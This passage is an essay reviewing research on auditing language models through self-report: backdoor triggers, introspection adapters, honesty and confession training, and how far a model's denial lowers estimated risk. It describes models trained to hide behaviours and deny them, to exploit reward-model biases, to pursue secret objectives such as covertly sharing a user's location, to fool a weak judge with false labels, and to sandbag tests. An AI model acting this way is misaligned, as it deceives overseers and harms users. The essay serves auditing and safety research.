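Betley and colleagues tested whether models could report having a backdoor. Wang and colleagues repeated one of these tests on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They trained it to take risks when a trigger was present and avoid them otherwise. The model learned this almost perfectly and applied it to examples it hadn't seen. But after fine-tuning, it did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had a backdoor.

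Later work cites this experiment as showing that self-awareness is severely limited when a behaviour appears only in response to a narrow trigger. One task on one model is limited evidence for such a strong claim, particularly as Wang and colleagues say that Betley and colleagues got better results on the same task.

Naming the trigger is harder. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned "A leads to B" tends to fail when it has to get from B back to A. A backdoored model has learned that a trigger leads to misconduct, but an auditor needs it to work back from the misconduct to the trigger. *Reversal training* adds examples in the opposite order, with the response before the prompt that produced it. Shen and colleagues report that this helped larger models such as GPT-4o in a test by Betley and colleagues,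 who showed the model a bad response and asked for a prompt that could have led to it.

Shen and colleagues tried the method on two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and asked them to name the trigger directly. They scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger and kept only the best guess for each question. The models scored 0 after ordinary fine-tuning. After reversal training, they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per question. Smaller models and harder triggers could both help explain the difference from the earlier result.

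The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning. Each model proposed a trigger, software added it to harmful requests, and the model earned reward if the trigger made it comply. After a short period of training, the models suddenly began to name their triggers much more accurately. But the reward depended on testing each guess on the model, so the training was partly trial and error. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models could have named their triggers from what they already knew.

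### Training models to describe themselves

The models in these experiments might have usable information about themselves that they don't normally report. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to train models to report it. Their five-step method uses an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model without changing its existing ones.

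1. Make hundreds of fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a known behaviour. One copy plays down fire risks, for example, and another brings up tidal pools in any conversation.
2. Write a correct description of each copy's behaviour, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
3. Attach the same adapter to one copy after another and ask general questions about unusual behaviour. Adjust only the adapter, so that each copy becomes more likely to give its own correct description.
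4. Collect reports from copies that were left out of step 3, have another model score them, and train the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones.
5. Attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same sort of question.

In symbols, let $M$ be the original model, $\Delta_i$ the change that gives copy $i$ its behaviour, and $A$ the adapter. Step 3 adjusts $A$ to reduce the average of

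$$-\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(\text{correct description of copy } i \mid \text{question}).$$

The question and the adapter are the same for every copy and only $\Delta_i$ differs, so the adapter can't succeed by learning one good answer. A copy can give the right description only by using information that fine-tuning put into its weights.

The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator questions each model using an auditing tool, then makes ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. The table shows this test and three others.

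| Models tested | Result with the adapter | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 AuditBench models | The investigator succeeded 59% of the time | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher | The right behaviour was among five guesses 57.8% of the time | – |
| A model trained to exploit a reward model's biases | The model admitted 16 of 52 behaviours | 2 of 52 without the adapter |
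| 2 models that hide their abilities in tests | 33.0% of answers claimed some behaviour of this kind | 15.8% for similar models without it |

The adapter leads by a modest six points on AuditBench, and getting ten guesses helps it. But the best tool that examined the models' internal workings reached only 44%, and the adapter described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models. These models had learned to deny their behaviour, so the adapter was also overcoming their concealment.

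The model in the third row is a replica of Anthropic's model organism, which seeks high scores from a reward model and denies doing so. The replica admitted 16 behaviours. Training had directly instilled 15 of them, and the other had appeared by generalization. An auditor would most like to get reports of behaviours that arise by generalization, but this is only one example.

The model also never reported that it was trying to get high scores, the aim that connects all 52 behaviours. The adapter had learned to state one behaviour per model, which may be why it didn't report a common cause. An auditor who knew the aim could work out what the model might do with a reward model it had never encountered. A list of 16 habits is much less useful for that. Similarly, the models in the second row reported that they would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher.

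Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out information that is already in the model. Even a single steering vector more than doubled how often one model gave correct reports. In one family of models, the adapter's accuracy on behaviours left out of its training rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size.

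The adapter is best at describing what has changed since a known starting point. In a smaller experiment, models reported two hidden behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when fine-tuning had introduced them after the adapter was trained. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviours were already in the model used to train the adapter. It might therefore be harder to get a company's model to report tendencies it picked up in pretraining.

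False reports are the method's main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the adapter often makes it report one anyway. The choice of training models also affects whether the adapter finds real flaws. In one comparison, adding a group of harmless models to its training cut the rate of correct reports on AuditBench from about 40.5% to 25.6%.

### An adapter made for one model

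In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tried to avoid relying on an adapter trained for other models. Their adapter, SAR, is specific to the model under audit and requires that model's fine-tuning data.

The researchers first look for an internal pattern that represents what the model learned. They run the fine-tuned model on up to 500 training prompts $P_i$ and an equal number of ordinary prompts $N_i$, then average the differences in its activations $h$:

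$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[h(P_i) - h(N_i)\bigr].$$

Next, they train an adapter that keeps $v$ active while the model answers general questions about itself. The idea is that a model normally answers such questions with stock phrases about being helpful, and the relevant pattern does not influence the answer. On its own, this step can make a model perform the behaviour instead of reporting it, for instance by answering in French instead of saying that it sometimes switches to French. The researchers therefore add a training term that keeps the model describing its behaviour in plain English.

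SAR was tested on eight versions of Qwen3, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Seven had a hidden behaviour, such as switching to French at a rare marker or giving dangerous advice after training on poisoned fish recipes. The eighth was a control and had none. Each version answered 100 general questions five times, and a question counted as a hit if any of its five answers described the target behaviour. For the control, the target was a harmless tendency to give thorough answers.

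SAR's average hit rate was 0.66, against 0.39 for the earlier adapter, but the bigger difference was in consistency. The earlier adapter scored 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases into English replies and 0.00 on the one that switches to French altogether. When the researchers recreated the first behaviour with different fine-tuning settings, the earlier adapter's score on it fell to 0.10. The two behaviours on which it scored perfectly may have been among its training examples, though Kutsyk and Zieliński couldn't confirm this.

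When the earlier adapter failed, the model usually gave a confident description of a behaviour it didn't have, rather than no answer or a stock one. On two of the models, at least 99% of answers were false reports of this kind. Across all eight models, the rate was 59% with the earlier adapter and 29% with SAR. This is a large improvement, but an auditor with a new model still has no list of correct answers to tell the true reports from the false ones.

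SAR's questions may encourage false reports. During training, the model continues answers that begin with phrases like "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual", so it never practises saying there is nothing to report. Even reports that named the right behaviour often got the circumstances wrong. A model might correctly report that it switches to French but invent a trigger, such as a user greeting it in Spanish.

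### Reports that go beyond the training examples

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can read it, so SAR is more useful if it also reveals how a model has generalized. Three of the seven behaviours test this, because the models had become misaligned in ways that went beyond their training examples. The researchers divided correct reports into narrow ones, such as a model saying that it gives the wrong capital of France, and broad ones, such as "I tend to say things that are not true".

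For the model trained on false trivia answers, a judging model classed 420 of SAR's 500 answers as correct and broad, compared with none for the earlier adapter. SAR also gave many more broad reports than the earlier adapter for the fish model. The earlier adapter did better on a model that had learned to associate numbers with former German cities and then began to bring up German nationalism.

The judging model labelled too many reports as broad. When independent raters checked a sample of the reports it had labelled broad, they agreed with the label for only 30% of them. If that share applied to the false-trivia model, about 126 of its 500 answers would still be broad.

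It isn't clear how much an auditor who has already read the training examples would learn from these reports. Every example for the false-trivia model is a false answer, so most readers would guess that the model might tell falsehoods elsewhere. The fish model is a better test, because a reader could reasonably expect it to be dangerous only in its recipes. An auditor could check by giving the training data to another capable model and asking it to predict how the fine-tuned one will behave. SAR would add something where its reports were right and those predictions were wrong.

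One experiment shows that SAR's accuracy depends on whether the model has learned the behaviour, not just on the training data. The researchers saved the French-switching model at five points during its training and made a separate adapter for each. All five adapters drew on the same training data. The researchers scored how well the model had learned the behaviour, from 0 to 1, by how much more French it produced with the marker than without. At the first two points, the score was at most 0.26 and SAR's hit rate was at most 0.08. At the last three, the score was at least 0.70 and the hit rate was above 0.50.

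### Settled behaviour and reportable behaviour

These studies show that a model can describe a tendency that no prompt in the interview has triggered, and sometimes one that its training never directly taught. An honest interview may therefore reveal a behaviour before it appears.

The design of these self-report tests rules out unsettled dispositions, because researchers need a correct answer to score a report. They therefore implant a behaviour, check that the model has it, and only then ask the model about it. Tests of generalized behaviour follow the same order. The fish model was already willing to give dangerous advice before anyone questioned it, and Kutsyk and Zieliński confirmed this before testing SAR.

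The early versions of the French-switching model come closest to an exception. At the first saved point, the model showed no sign of the behaviour, but the rest of its planned training would make it switch to French almost every time. Anyone who knew the training plan could already have forecast that the model would switch to French at the marker. SAR almost never produced this forecast, which is expected if reports depend on what is in the weights at the time.

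That experiment had only one likely outcome, however. A proper test needs a model that could still go either way.

### An experiment with the goal left open

Suppose researchers train a model to book travel for a company's staff. In every training example, the cheapest ticket also has the lowest emissions, and the model learns to book it. The goals "save money" and "cut emissions" fit these examples equally well, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun. They lead to different bookings only when the cheapest ticket has higher emissions than another.

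The examples must not hint at which goal is intended. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on 6,000 short dialogues about the models' identity, after filtering out anything that stated or implied a preference, desire, intention or action. A separate model checked every dialogue, so that any later effect on behaviour couldn't have come directly from the examples. Booking examples have to contain actions, but the same kind of check could remove every stated or implied reason for them.

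Training many models this way and interviewing them at the end would be useful, but it would test only dormant dispositions. To test unsettled ones, researchers have to interview the model before the runs separate.

1. Train a model partway on the ambiguous bookings and save it. Call this the *parent*.
2. Interview a copy of the parent. Describe the training still to come, and ask for the probability that the finished model will book the cheapest ticket when the two goals conflict.
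3. Make 40 more copies of the parent and finish training each one on ambiguous bookings, with a different random seed.
4. Interview each finished copy about what it would do.
5. Give every finished copy many bookings where the goals conflict, and record what it does.

The interviews describe the deciding situation, so the researchers must keep the transcripts out of all later training. They should also ask a different model, which has seen the training examples and the plan, to make the same forecasts. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether a correct answer from the parent reflects more than general knowledge about how such models turn out.

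To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each finished copy always pursues one of the two goals. Let $p$ be the share that book the cheapest ticket, and $q$ the probability that the parent gave. If we score the forecast by its average squared error over the copies, the error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right is the parent's mistake about the odds, which better self-knowledge could reduce to zero. The parent's answer cannot reduce the second term, which comes from differences between the copies that arise after the interview. If 24 of the 40 copies book the cheapest ticket, $p$ is 0.6. A parent that answers "it will book the cheapest" has $q = 1$ and an error of 0.40, while one that answers 0.6 still has an error of 0.24. Once the copies are finished, each could in principle predict its own behaviour without error.

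If all 40 copies made the same choice, the parent and the training plan together would already have determined that choice, and premise 2 would be false for this behaviour. If the copies split, then according to the argument about interviews, finished copies could learn to report their own goals, but no parent could report which goal a particular copy would have.

A parent might still be able to estimate the odds. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with several parents to see whether those with a higher $p$ also gave a higher $q$. If they did, and the outside model couldn't match them, a model would have some information about what it was likely to become. With only 40 copies, the estimate of $p$ would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so the experiment wouldn't detect small differences between parents.

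The copies might not split if they differed only in random seed. Chang and colleagues found that changing the order of safety training made little difference to which jailbreaks worked on a model. The researchers might therefore have to vary the later data as well, using several sets that a company could plausibly choose between. The parent's forecast would then have to cover all the sets, and $p$ would depend partly on how often the researchers used each one.

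The researchers could also attach an introspection adapter to the parent, but current adapters would probably make it name a goal even if it had none. A fair test would need an adapter trained partly on models that have nothing to report, for which the correct answer is "not yet determined". The researchers would also have to remove the adapter before staging the bookings, because an adapter that improves the interview could also change which ticket the model books. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to describe itself can change the behaviour it describes.

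## What a sincere denial shows

Suppose a model tells an auditor that it would not copy itself, and the auditor has good reason to think it isn't lying. The more often models that *would* copy themselves give the same answer, the less it should reassure the auditor.

### How far a denial lowers the risk

In an invented example, an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in some situation. A model that would misbehave denies it 95% of the time, and one that would not denies it 99% of the time. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would misbehave, and 95 of those deny it. The other 900 would behave well, and 891 of those deny it. So 95 of the 986 denials are wrong, and an auditor who hears a denial should put the chance of misconduct at

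$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.095}{0.986} \approx 9.6\%.$$

The interview lowers the estimate by less than half a percentage point. If models could report the tendency, and those that had it denied it only 40% of the time, a denial would lower the estimate to $0.040/0.931 \approx 4.3\%$.

An admission is more informative than a denial. In the first case, 5 admissions come from misbehaving models and 9 from the others, so an admission raises the estimated chance of misbehavior to 5 in 14, or 36%. In the second case it raises the estimate to 60 in 69, or 87%. An interview can therefore be worth holding even when a denial would provide almost no information.

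Asking the model the same question ten times adds little, because Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about themselves stay much the same when the question is repeated. Real denial rates can also make a denial less informative than the invented rates do. If every model denies something, as all of Blandfort and Pawar's models did about using a forbidden tool, a denial leaves the estimate unchanged at 10%.

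A model that would misbehave may deny it because it conceals the tendency or because it has nothing to report. Let $k$ be the share of misbehaving models that have usable information about their tendency, and $h$ the chance that such a model admits it. Assume that the rest answer as well-behaved models do, with a denial 99% of the time. The denial rate among misbehaving models is then

$$k(1-h) + 0.99(1-k).$$

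| Share of misbehaving models that could report the tendency ($k$) | Estimate after a denial if they all conceal it ($h=0$) | Estimate after a denial if they all admit it ($h=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 4% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| 60% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 10.1% | 0% |

A perfectly honest model's denial is strong evidence only if the model has good information about the disposition in question. No model has information yet about an unsettled disposition, so a sincere denial of one is no evidence that it won't appear. Sincere denials may also be weak evidence about many settled dispositions, because models predict themselves poorly.

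### What honesty training adds

Developers can train models to be more honest, which raises $h$. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) imagine a "truth serum" that makes everything a model writes truthful to the best of its knowledge. Even this serum would not change $k$. Kutsyk and Zieliński note that methods for drawing out honest answers assume the model already knows the hidden information, in the sense that it sometimes reveals it.

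Honesty training can work very well when that assumption holds. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations from 385 school-level questions. The model gave a false answer in half of the conversations and a correct one in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly, so the training taught it both to make mistakes and to admit them.

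The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, with instructions that stated a hidden objective and told the model to keep it secret. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while choosing only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while arranging to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and what it was.

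They scored the yes-or-no answers with a measure called F1. If $P$ is the share of admissions that are correct and $R$ is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted anything and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98, and when it had no hidden objective, at most 1% of its answers were false admissions. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

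In the table's terms, the experiment fixed $k$ at 100% by writing the objective into the model's input, and the training raised $h$ from zero to nearly one. The interview revealed only what the model had been instructed to do. The models completed their hidden objectives in 45% to 100% of runs but admitted to having them whether or not they had succeeded, so an auditor who wanted to know if somebody had received the user's location would still have to check the email records.

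A further experiment suggests that the training strengthens the connection between what a model believes and what it reports. Li and colleagues collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong every time, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests it believed those answers. Most of the honesty about hidden objectives disappeared when they trained the model to call these answers false, which they were, and much of it came back when they trained the model to call them true. Strengthening this connection can't give a model a belief about a future act if it has none.

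Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a model that can put its objective into words, and that a model trained on examples of behaviour might learn to pursue an objective without being able to do so. They also warn that objectives acquired in training may work differently from objectives given in a prompt. Every admission also broke an instruction to keep quiet, and the training made the model less likely to follow its standing instructions when a user's request conflicted with them (it followed them 61% of the time, down from 72%). This may account for some of the admissions, though the researchers doubt that it was the main cause.

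Honesty training is hard to test on objectives acquired in training, because a researcher has to know what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to say false things. For most, they found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said, so they built 13 models of their own and used the models' written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

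Honesty could also help if it included admitting ignorance. In the earlier case, only 4 of the 100 misbehaving models have anything to report. If the other 96 answered "I don't know" instead of "I would not", no misbehaving model would issue a denial. A denial would then be excellent evidence, though the auditor would hear very few of them. To train this, developers would have to work out which questions a model can't answer about itself and reward it for saying that it doesn't know.

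### Reports made after the act

Once a model has acted, it has something definite to describe, and the description can often be checked against a record. OpenAI uses this in training models to produce *confessions*. After answering a user, the model writes a second output about whether it followed its instructions. A judging model rewards this output only for honesty, and an admission does not reduce the model's reward on the original task.

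Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect confession training to produce honest reports. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. This is usually easy because the model can point to what it did wrong. In one experiment, a model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to fool a weak judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge got worse at spotting these failures during training, yet the same judge was enough to train confessions that became almost perfectly accurate.

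A judge can easily verify a confession such as "This sentence doesn't have 12 words", but can't check a forecast such as "I would copy myself if I got file access" unless somebody stages the situation. If a judge rewarded answers for sounding honest, a model could learn to produce convincing admissions or denials with no connection to what it would do. Barak and colleagues call confessions retrospective by nature. They also found that models more often failed to confess when they had misbehaved through confusion than when they had done so on purpose, and they expect that a model might not confess to things nobody thought to ask about.

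In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tested a method of reviewing past acts on a model that had learned not to confess. The model was a replica of Anthropic's model organism, which exploits a reward model's biases and denies doing so. The researchers keep an adapter off while the model answers a user, then switch it on and tell the model to review its answer and end the review with "pass" or "fail".

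The best version caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of the clean ones, for an overall accuracy of 96%. Without the adapter, the model never admitted to exploiting a bias. The original Llama model, from which the replica was made, reviewed the same answers with an overall accuracy of 72% and caught only 46.1% of those that exploited a bias.

This gap shows that the adapter drew on something the replica had learned, because the biases were fictional and the original Llama had never encountered them. It doesn't show that a model has special insight into its own actions, since an outside reviewer with a list of the biases might have done just as well. In another version, the researchers stopped the adapter from changing how the model processed the original conversation, so the review had to use the same internal states that had produced the answer. Overall accuracy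 fell to between 85% and 87%. The better reviews came from processing the whole conversation again with altered weights, rather than from those original states.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the useful information is in the transcript. In one test, the original GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks, and the honesty-trained model answered questions about them as if it had done them itself. The honesty-trained model was only slightly worse at revealing that there was a hidden objective, though it gave fewer details.

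Even after acting, a model may be unable to report what it did wrong. In Dietz and colleagues' experiments, the reviews transferred well to most kinds of misconduct the adapter hadn't been trained on, but did very badly on made-up statistics. The researchers suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case there is no hidden knowledge for a review to reveal.

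A model can also give a useful report when there is no act to review. Dietz and colleagues switched on the adapter in an empty conversation and told the model to talk about itself. The model often admitted to exploiting a reward model and listed some of the biases, although the researchers give no success rate. This disposition was dormant, like the behaviours that introspection adapters reveal, so the model already had something to report.

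### Whether asking can settle the answer

If "I would not" is a decision, asking for it might settle a disposition that was still open.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how long such an effect lasts. The researchers gave 11 models a questionnaire about a specific behaviour and a task that measured it, either in the same conversation or in separate ones. Neither part told the model to be consistent. They repeated this with each model under 54 combinations of sampling temperature, random seed, instructions and questionnaire version, and calculated how closely the model's answers tracked its behaviour across them.

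| Behaviour | Correlation of answers with behaviour, one conversation | Correlation of answers with behaviour, separate conversations | Correlation of behaviour in one setup with behaviour in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

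The second row shows that the questionnaire changed how models behaved. Their answers about social pressure were fairly similar in both setups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour with the questionnaire in view had no relation to their behaviour without it. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that such questions aren't neutral, because models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it. An auditor's question that presents misconduct as reasonable might therefore encourage it.

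So an interview can settle a model's disposition for the rest of that conversation, but the effect didn't last beyond it. Across separate conversations, only two of the 11 models gave answers that still tracked their behaviour overall. For one large Qwen model, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Even within one conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to act against what it had said.

Implicit bias was different because the behaviour was nearly identical with and without the questionnaire, so training had probably already determined it. The more firmly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. An auditor who knew this could reverse the answers and still use them to predict behaviour, as long as the self-reports were wrong in a consistent way.

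The researchers also gave models detailed characters to play, to see whether a stable identity would help. The characters made the models' self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not bring any model's behaviour into line with its answers. The same denial in several sessions is therefore weak evidence of a lasting tendency.

Models' answers still mostly failed to match their behaviour when researchers replaced questions borrowed from human psychology with statements written for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 new statements about things language models do, such as refusing too much or agreeing too readily. Each of the 25 models responded to every statement 30 times. The one exception to the mismatch was long-windedness.

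An auditor can distinguish consistency within a conversation from a lasting tendency by running the same task with no interview, after an interview in the same conversation, and after an interview in a separate one. Suppose a model gives in to a pushy customer 10% of the time after an interview in the same conversation, and 40% of the time in the other two conditions. The interview has a real effect, but only within its own conversation, so customers who start new conversations will still find that the model gives in 40% of the time. An auditor who always interviewed the model just before testing it would report 10%.

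### Four questions an auditor could ask

The value of an interview question depends on what fact would make its answer true. The four questions below sound alike, but their answers depend on very different facts.

| Question | What would make the answer true | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A past act: "Did you share the user's location?" | What happened in that run | Read the logs and the email records |
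| A present inclination: "Do you look for forbidden routes when the permitted one is blocked?" | How the current weights respond across an agreed range of inputs | Run many varied tests |
| An exact input: "What would you do if you received this prompt?" | The probabilities that the weights and sampling settings determine | Run the prompt many times |
| A loosely described future: "Would you copy yourself if you got file access?" | The weights, together with the details, surroundings and later training that the question leaves open | Stage several versions, or wait |

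A model's answers about its past acts are the safest to rely on, as long as it has the transcript. In a new session without one, it can only guess. "Why did you do it?" is harder to check than "What did you do?", because logs record commands and messages but not motives.

To test a model's report about a present inclination, the auditor has to decide beforehand which inputs count. Otherwise, almost any result could seem to confirm the report. Even a correct report may not show how often the model acts on the inclination.

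A model's answer about an exact input is the least useful in itself, since the auditor can run the prompt. But the auditor can compare such answers with the model's behavior to measure how far to trust its other answers. If the model misbehaves in 40 staged situations and had denied beforehand that it would in 38 of them, its denial rate is 95%. That is the same figure as in the first calculation, but measured rather than assumed. The rate may still be different in situations that nobody can stage.

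Auditors most want to ask about future situations that they can describe only loosely, and a yes or no is a poor form of answer to such questions. Asking the model to compare two situations seems to work better. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two described situations was more likely to bring out a behaviour in them, the answers correlated with the models' actual behaviour at 0.22, compared with 0.04 when they asked for a rate. A model can make this comparison without stating an incriminating number, but the auditor doesn't learn how large the risk is. Where nobody can measure the behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking what AI agents in general would do, or measuring a similar model. Either method gives the same information as a self-report, with less bias in the model's favour.

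### When to ask again

An interview is evidence about the model as it was at the time. Further training can change the model's behaviour, its answers or both. Li and colleagues' honesty training greatly changed what GPT-4.1 said about its hidden objectives, but made no significant difference to how often it completed them or went undetected by a monitor. After new training, the old denial rates may no longer hold, so the auditor needs to repeat both the questions and the staged tests.

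A model with memory may carry its denial into later sessions, where it could influence the model as the questionnaire did for social pressure. The model's other notes may have the opposite effect, so the auditor should question and test the model with its notes attached, including notes from real work.

When a model gets new tools, the auditor should interview it again and ask a better question. Before the company builds the file system, the auditor can only ask what the model would do with "access". Afterwards, the auditor can put the actual tool descriptions, permissions and folders in a prompt and watch what the model does.
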